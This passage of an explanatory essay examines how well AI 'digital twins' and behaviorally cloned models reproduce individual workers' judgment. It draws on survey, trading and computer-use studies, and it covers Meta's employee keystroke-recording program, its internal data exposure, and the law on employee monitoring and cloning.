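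Always giving the most common answer already earns a score of 75%, so a twin that scores 92% is less complete a copy than its score suggests. The share of the remaining gap that a twin closes is more informative. People's own consistency is 20.2 percentage points above the most common answer. A twin given demographics recovers 1.1 of those points, one given the interview recovers 10.1, and one given both the interview and the survey recovers 13.5, about two-thirds. This is much stronger evidence that twins capture what is particular to a person than the 19 studies found.

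Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview, but participants had still stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and had said enough to infer the answers to another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work. The person's way of speaking added little, since bullet-point summaries of the interviews scored 68.7%, almost as much as the transcripts.

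The twins were worse at predicting how participants acted. In five economic games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with someone else, twins given interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 of the scale on average, compared with 0.27 for twins given only demographics and 0.28 for guessing the average choice. People's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values affect their behavior when there is something to gain. A file based on what the adjuster says about fairness could have the same weakness, while a log of her payments wouldn't.

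In the same study, training improved on prompting alone. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, matched 69.0% of answers when it was only given the interview and survey. Park and colleagues then trained it on other participants' files and their answers to the target questions, and it matched 75.2% of answers from people it had not seen. Training with demographics instead of the files gave only 62.2%. The model learned from this training how facts about people in general relate to their answers, but the individual's own details still came from the prompt. This differs from the cloning done with the chess models, which learned from each player's own moves.

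### What belongs in the file

Results differ so much between studies partly because some records are more relevant to the questions than others. *Synthetic Personalities* gave twins of 500 people up to 766 of each person's answers to a German household survey, then tested the twins on 183 other questions chosen at random from the same survey. The best accuracy was 0.788 and the best correlation was 0.590. For one model, the full record raised accuracy by about 11 points compared with giving the model no personal information. The gain was 1.4 points in the studies by Peng and colleagues, which tested twins on new topics, where earlier answers helped less.

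Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, tested digital twins on a task closer to business use. They interviewed American homeowners about windows and doors for about half an hour each, then had the twins predict the same people's reactions to real advertisements and marketing claims. Twins built from the interviews predicted these reactions better than twins given only demographics. People said more when an AI system asked follow-up questions, but those interviews produced no better twins than interviews with a fixed list of questions.

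Deng and colleagues also compared the reasons that people and their twins gave. Some errors arose because people reacted quickly to a picture or video, whereas their twins reasoned more deliberately. Other errors came from questions that had little to do with the interview. Adding the person's response to one similar task improved the predicted ratings.

A file can therefore contain demonstrations as well as descriptions. An insurer could include twenty of the adjuster's past claims with her decisions, which would give the twin examples of her judgment without her having to explain it. The language models given eight of an annotator's past judgments worked this way. But a prompt has room for only a small part of a long record, so someone has to choose which claims represent her.

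Everyday messages may be a poor substitute. In the personality study by Di Cursi and colleagues, adding people's social-media posts to the prompt did not consistently improve the twins' answers, and longer samples did not steadily reduce the errors. The experiment used older models and a personality questionnaire, so the result may not apply to a colleague's work chats, which are at least about the job.

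It is less clear whether summarizing the material does harm, as it might in COLLEAGUE.SKILL. In *Synthetic Personalities*, all three models were more accurate with the original questions and answers than with a written summary when they had the full record. For one model, accuracy was 0.773 with the originals and 0.725 with the summary. Peng and colleagues, however, found that a summary a tenth as long did about as well as the full record.

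### Missing mistakes

Prompted twins also tend to show more knowledge than the people they imitate. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave twins of American survey respondents a set of classic tests of biased judgment. The real respondents had shown 16 effects, and the twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of them, depending on the model.

When people are asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, their guesses tend to move toward a number mentioned beforehand. In a test of this effect, twins based on one model almost always gave the correct answer, 54. In a vaccine scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine because they would rather risk harm by doing nothing than by acting. The twins' refusal rates ranged from 0.2% to 9.4% across the five models for which Zhang and Ma list them.

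Peng and colleagues also found that their twins were more knowledgeable and rational than the people they imitated, with one exception. The twins strongly tended to stick with a preselected option in a famous published experiment, but not in a new experiment testing the same tendency. The famous experiment was probably in the model's training data, so a twin's apparent bias may reflect that data rather than the person.

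The clean-up effect removes only random slips, but a prompted twin can also lose the person's systematic errors, because the language model's own knowledge replaces them. An employer who only wants good decisions may welcome this. But these errors help distinguish one person from another, as blunders did for chess players, and the model's knowledge is just as likely to replace an expert's correct judgment when most writing on the subject is wrong.

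### From answers to decisions

*Beyond Behavioral Accuracy* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested twins on a sequence of actual decisions, which are closer to deciding a case at work than survey answers are. Eighty volunteers traded American shares with virtual money at real market prices. At the close of each trading day, language models received the volunteer's current portfolio, the past week's trades and browsing, the market news and a profile of the volunteer's habits. They predicted what the volunteer would do the next day.

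| Method | Days predicted correctly | Trading days caught |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict no trade | 75.2% | 0% |
| Predict a trade if the person traded today | 79.8% | 51.8% |
| Most accurate language model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 79.2% | 34.9% |
| Model that caught the most trading days (Gemini 3 Flash) | 68.6% | 76.6% |

None of the seven models reliably beat the simple rule about today's trades. One model predicted trades on 26.6% of days, close to the true 24.8%, but identified only 59% of the days when people traded. The models also had trouble predicting which shares people would trade. On days when a volunteer sold something, only 42.9% of the best models' lists of up to five shares included one that the volunteer sold.

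He and colleagues then removed one kind of information at a time from GPT-5.6-Sol's prompt. Removing the recent trades lowered its accuracy in predicting whether people would trade by 23.5 points, while removing the long-term profile, the part most like a file about a person, lowered it by 0.2. The model was mostly extending the latest behavior, much like the driving copies that repeated the previous action. Removing the profile did change 60% of its lists of shares, though the changed lists were not necessarily worse.

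Each volunteer also rated one of the model's explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. The explanations averaged 3.40 for how well they fitted the person's general strategy and 2.43 for how well they fitted the reasons for the particular decision. A description can match someone's usual approach without explaining why they made a particular trade. The volunteers ranged from inexperienced to experienced and had no money at stake, so professional traders might be easier or harder to predict.

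A file about one doctor might have to supply a lot of individual information. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed strongly about individual cases, while each language model gave nearly the same recommendation every time. The physicians' median disagreement was 0.855 on an entropy scale, which corresponds to a split of about 72 to 28 if each case has two options and the scale runs from 0 to 1. The models' answers were no more variable on the cases that divided the physicians most. These were general models, not twins, but a twin of a doctor in the minority would start from a model that leans firmly one way, and the file would have to overcome that leaning.

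*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do office work, lists twins of professionals among the open research problems. Xu and colleagues separate *professional competence*, the quality of the work, from *personal fidelity*, which concerns whose judgment the work represents. Two competent analysts can draw different conclusions from the same records. They propose testing a twin on new cases that the real person also decides from comparable information, and comparing the twin with an agent given only the person's preferences.

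A company could run such a test for the departed engineer on 100 code changes she reviewed in her last month, using a file made only from earlier material. Suppose she raised 80 objections. An agent with no file finds 50 of them, one with a file about her whole team finds 62, and one with a file about her finds 64. The file about her would then add two objections beyond the team file, and the company could get most of the benefit by writing down what the whole team does.

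## Meta's recording of its employees at their computers

A file about the departed engineer holds what she wrote to colleagues. Software on her computer could also have recorded how she worked, without requiring anything from her. In April 2026, Meta began installing such software on the computers of most of its American staff. Meta wanted to teach AI models to use computers, and there is no sign that it has tried to copy any individual employee.

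Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) describes Meta's Model Capability Initiative (MCI), based on internal memos. The program recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and took occasional screenshots. According to one memo, Meta's models had trouble with tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. A spokesman said Meta would use the data only for training and had safeguards to protect sensitive content, but did not say what it would exclude.

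Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a larger plan in which AI agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Meta was about to lay off a tenth of its workforce, and some employees feared that they were training their replacements.

When an employee asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied that nobody could on a work laptop, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. The software could record Gmail, so he suggested not checking personal email at work. More than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition to scrap the program. By early June, Meta was letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, as Toohey (2026) reports in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*.

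On June 18 an employee found that others inside the company could open some of the recorded data, and a first attempt to fix the problem failed, according to Outlook Business. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that an internal notice put the number of exposed tables at 45,000, whose contents included private conversations and performance data. Meta said it had no sign that any employee had looked at the data improperly, and suspended the program on June 22. Bosworth later said a researcher had put a transformed version of the data in the wrong place.

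The program was still suspended in September, and Meta said participation would be optional if it resumed. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) found no further change as of the end of October.

Accounts conflict on whether Meta used the recordings to train a model, and Token Runner takes no side. In April a Meta spokesman told Reuters that the recordings would be among the inputs for training its agents. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta has not explained whether it did so. Bosworth's story about the researcher shows that somebody was processing the recordings, but not that anyone trained a model on them.

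### Smart people and dropdown menus

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the program by saying that models learn from watching "really smart people do things," and that Meta's staff were on average more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to produce such data. That would be a good reason to record how employees make decisions, but it is a weaker reason to record how they use dropdown menus, since contractors can presumably use those just as well.

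Bosworth, by contrast, says in The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’* that variety matters far more than volume for training the models, because many recordings of the same thing get "collapsed into one example." He may have been speaking loosely, but merging repeats would remove much of what makes a record personal. Suppose a support specialist handles 100 refund requests that look alike on the screen, approves 90 and refuses 10. A model trained on all 100 with the cloning formula would reproduce her 90% approval rate, but if merging leaves one approval and one refusal, the model will give each a probability of 50%.

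One good example of each menu may be enough to teach a model to use it. But a person's habits are actions they repeat, and the chess models needed thousands of games to learn them.

### From clicks to training examples

A raw recording is a list of events, such as a click at a certain point on the screen, each with a time and a screenshot. To turn it into demonstrations, a program merges single keystrokes into larger actions, such as typing a word, and pairs each action with the screen as it looked beforehand. Standard behavioral cloning then trains the model to predict the next action from the screen, the last few actions and a written instruction.

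Pairing a click with a screenshot from the same instant can cause a problem similar to the brake light. The pointer is already on the button, so a model trained on that screenshot could learn to click wherever the pointer is. When the model is used, nobody will have moved the pointer to the button first. *OpenCUA* (2025), an open project that recorded people doing more than 22,000 computer tasks, avoids this by using a screenshot from before the pointer started to move.

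The project also found that training on screenshots and actions alone produced weak models, so its researchers had a language model write out reasoning for each recorded step and trained on that too. A model with 32 billion parameters then completed 34.8% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark that uses ordinary desktop software. The added reasoning evidently helped, but the language model supplied only a plausible reason after the fact, and the person may have had a different one.

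*VideoAgentTrek* (2025) used 39,000 YouTube tutorial videos instead of input logs. Its program inferred from the images where people had clicked and what they had typed, which yielded 1.52 million steps. Training on these before the usual fine-tuning raised success on the same test from 9.3% to 15.8%.

Both projects measured whether the model finished the task. A model could pass while working quite differently from anyone in the recordings, so the scores give little evidence of how much of the demonstrators' judgment it learned.

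A program like MCI also has the difficulty that its recordings don't come with written instructions. Paid volunteers are usually given a task in words, which can go straight into the training data, but an employee's ordinary work has no such label, and she may be doing several things at once.

### Recovering the task behind the clicks

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, try to supply the missing labels. Their method works in three stages.

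1. A model that reads images compares the screenshots from just before and just after each event and describes what changed. A click at coordinates (1900.8, 29.5) becomes "bring the Codex app to the foreground." The program groups these descriptions into larger units, such as submitting a request for a design change.
2. It goes through the units in order and assigns each to a task, or opens a new task if none fits. To hold a task together across several apps, it keeps a list of names that recur in it, such as a file or a web address. At the end it merges tasks that turn out to have the same purpose.
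3. For each task it builds two outlines separately. One divides the goal into smaller goals, and the other describes the order of work, including loops such as "do this for each account" or "repeat until the test passes." It then adjusts the outlines until they agree.

The researchers tested the program on 38 recorded sessions, totaling 42.8 hours, in which people did office and technical tasks. To imitate a day of interruptions, they cut up between 2 and 15 sessions and shuffled the pieces together. The program sorted the pieces back into tasks with a score of 0.974, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and its count of the tasks was off by about half a task on average. Pieces from unrelated sessions are probably easier to sort than pieces from a real afternoon in which three tasks concern the same customer.

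For uncut sessions, one AI judge found that the inferred tasks matched the assigned one in 36 of 38, and another judge found 34. The descriptions of individual steps were less reliable, and the judges disagreed about how far the method was ahead:

| Share of step descriptions judged accurate | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Existing summary method | 30.3% | 68.6% |
| New method | 74.9% | 87.8% |

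Accuracy under the first judge dropped to 66.7% when people were correcting errors or searching around, which they did in nearly nine out of ten sessions. An expert's judgment may be most visible in those stretches.

Jiang and colleagues then turned the outlines into skills, the same kind of instruction folder that COLLEAGUE.SKILL writes about a person. For each of 20 groups of tasks, software wrote a skill from one successful demonstration, and an agent used it on other tasks in the group. The agent solved 8.57% of tasks without a skill, 10.00% with skills written by experts, 14.29% with the best competing method and 18.57% with the new method. The paper reports the improvement over the best competing method as a 30% gain. The percentages would fit a test of 70 tasks, in which case the agent solved 13 tasks instead of 10.

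The experts' own instructions helped this agent surprisingly little, even though judges rated them the most complete. Experts leave things out when they explain, as the colonoscopy teachers did, but omissions don't seem to be the problem here. The agent ran on a small model, which may have been better at following an outline of one worked case.

A program normally consists of steps in order, loops, and choices of the form "if this, do that." The method deliberately leaves the choices out of its outlines, because a recording shows what a person did and not the alternatives she passed over. The work of approving refunds consists mainly of such choices.

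### A refund after a hallway conversation

Suppose the support specialist works for a company that refunds renewals for up to 30 days. One afternoon a customer writes on day 41.

| What happens | What the recording holds |
|---|---|
| The specialist reads that the customer paid $480 for a renewal she had tried to cancel | The message, the date and the page with the 30-day rule |
| In the hallway, an engineer mentions that the cancel button was broken that week | Twelve minutes without any input |
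| Back at her desk, she thinks of offering a credit and decides that it would be unfair | The pointer resting near a menu |
| She approves the refund and picks "goodwill" as the reason, because the menu has nothing closer | Two clicks and the word "goodwill" |
| Six weeks later, the customer buys a larger plan | Nothing connected with the refund |

The recording shows exactly how to issue a refund. A model trained on it could learn which menu to open and which code the form requires, and Meta said it wanted examples of that kind. But the recording is misleading about why this customer got her money back, because it gives the reason as "goodwill" when the company owed her the refund.

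Suppose the specialist gets 50 late refund requests in a year, refuses 40, and approves 10 after hearing something away from her desk. A copy that always picks the likelier action refuses all 50. It agrees with her 80% of the time but is wrong about every customer the fault harmed, much like the copies of doctors whose records omitted blood pressure. If she is usually away from her desk before she makes an exception, a copy with access to the timing could learn to grant refunds after a pause, because twelve idle minutes predict an approval.

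Jiang and colleagues' method would probably describe the steps correctly and name the goal as settling a refund request, but it has no way to include the engineer's remark. A language model asked to write the missing reasoning would have the code and might write that she wanted to keep a customer happy.

The company could easily close some of the gaps by linking each refund to the customer's later purchases and complaints, and by letting the specialist type a reason instead of choosing one from a menu. The credit she considered is harder to capture, because she would have to report a two-second thought fifty times a year, and she might well make it sound more orderly than it was.

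### Working while recorded

People who know that software is recording them can change what it records. Meta's 30-minute pauses were for sensitive work, so a model trained on the remaining recordings would have fewer examples of how people handle sensitive matters. Exemptions also skew the data if the people who ask for them differ from those who don't. For example, a team of cautious engineers might be missing entirely.

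Recording can also push conversations off the screen. An employee who learns that private messages ended up in tables open to the whole company has a reason to discuss sensitive matters in person, so the recording misses more of what lies behind her decisions. She may also follow written procedure more closely while the software runs, in which case the log shows her following it more often than she normally does. The reports about MCI describe anger and low morale, but they don't measure any change in how people worked, so the size of these effects is unknown.

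Most people will probably go on working much as before and keep a few subjects off the computer.

### A copy of last year's expert

Even a complete recording leaves out what the specialist would have learned after it ended. Suppose, with invented figures, that she gets 80% of refund decisions right and a copy without her random slips gets 84%. If she improves by 2 percentage points a year and the copy stays fixed, she matches it after two years and is ahead in the third. An employer who compares them only on the day the copy is finished will choose the copy. In a job that changes quickly, the copy could also get worse while she improves.

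How fast a copy goes out of date will depend on the work. The chess players' habits outlasted the training period, but the priorities behind liver transplants shifted several times in 25 years.

She improves partly by seeing the results of her decisions. If a customer she refused disputes the charge and wins, she handles the next such case differently. The recording shows how she works after ten years of learning this way, but it contains very little of what a copy would need to learn from its own decisions.

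Bosworth wanted agents to learn from the cases where employees "felt the need to intervene". This resembles DAgger, in which the expert corrects the copy in the situations the copy has reached, and it would pass some of the expert's later learning on to the copy. But it works only for mistakes that a reviewer catches. A reviewer who sees a refusal that looks correct on day 41 will let it stand unless she too has heard about the cancel button, and she may have less reason to talk to engineers if she now spends the day checking an agent's refunds. Her own skill may also fade, as it did among the doctors who had grown used to AI during colonoscopies.

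Retraining on the latest records doesn't solve this, because once the agent makes most of the decisions, most of the records are of its own decisions.

### What the law allows

Little in American law prevented Meta from recording its staff in the United States. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that federal law does not limit how employers monitor workers, and that state laws at most require employers to inform workers in broad terms. New York, for example, requires written notice when someone is hired.

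Meta did not run the program in Europe. Valerio De Stefano of York University in Toronto told Reuters that the practice would probably violate the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. German courts allow keystroke logging only in exceptional cases. In 2017 the Federal Labor Court ruled that an employer could not use a keylogger's records to justify dismissing a programmer, because it had no concrete suspicion of a crime or serious misconduct when it installed the software. That case concerned secret monitoring for discipline, so it does not settle whether an employer could run a program that it announces and uses only for training AI. The employer would still need a legal ground for collecting so much data.

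These rules cover the monitoring of employees. In *The Law of Employee Distillation and Cloning*, Yang Chen of City University of Hong Kong examines what an employer may build from the data it produces. Chen argues that American workers face a "rights mirage," in which several bodies of law seem to protect them but none gives them much control.

- Privacy law covers only narrow kinds of intrusive collection, and data protection is patchy.
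- Copyright often favors employers. Under the American Copyright Act, a company owns what its employees write as part of their jobs, so the engineer's review comments were never hers.
- Trade secret law distinguishes a firm's secrets from an employee's general skill and experience. That distinction helps her take her skill to a new job, but it doesn't obviously stop the old employer from keeping a copy.
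- The right of publicity protects people against commercial use of their identity. It rarely extends to the way an ordinary employee works.
- Contract law treats a signature as consent, even if the alternative was not to have the job.

Employers also have a reasonable case. They paid for the work and already own most of the documents, and losing the only expert on something can badly hurt a firm, as Campbell Soup feared. Meta could also point out that teaching a model to use a menu takes nothing from the person who demonstrated it. Chen accepts that copying employees may raise productivity in the short run and does not want to ban it.

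The objection is that the harm doesn't fall only on firms. Chen expects resistance, less sharing of knowledge, less effort to learn skills, and more difficulty changing jobs, as well as harm to people's dignity and autonomy. The article recommends notice, meaningful consent or bargaining, limits on use, compensation, and some collective say. Meta gave notice at the start but offered something like consent only after the protests.

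Chen's argument is about systems that reproduce one employee's style and judgment, so it applies more to a digital twin than to MCI. Training a model on keyboard shortcuts from thousands of employees takes little from any one of them. The employees can still object to the recording, which captured far more than shortcuts.

Chinese law formally gives employees more protection. Caixin Global (2026) reports that copying an employee may infringe personality rights, which protect things such as a person's name and likeness, and that the Personal Information Protection Law requires an employer's processing of personal information to be necessary for managing staff. But proving that a company trained a model on a particular employee's data is extremely difficult. The ownership of a skill distilled from someone's work is also unsettled, according to Work in China's *AI clones spark debate on workplace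 ethics*. Some experts quoted by Caixin want "data dividends," which would give workers a share of the value their extracted skills produce.

Sharing out dividends would require knowing whose records mattered. For a copy of one person, the test that matched chess players to their models may help establish this. An employee who kept a record of her later decisions could ask a court to compare how well a suspected clone and a generic model predict them. If the clone predicted her decisions distinctly better than the generic model did, but predicted her colleagues' decisions no better, that would be fair evidence that it was trained on her records. The test would probably not identify any individual's contribution to a model trained on the pooled clicks of a whole workforce.
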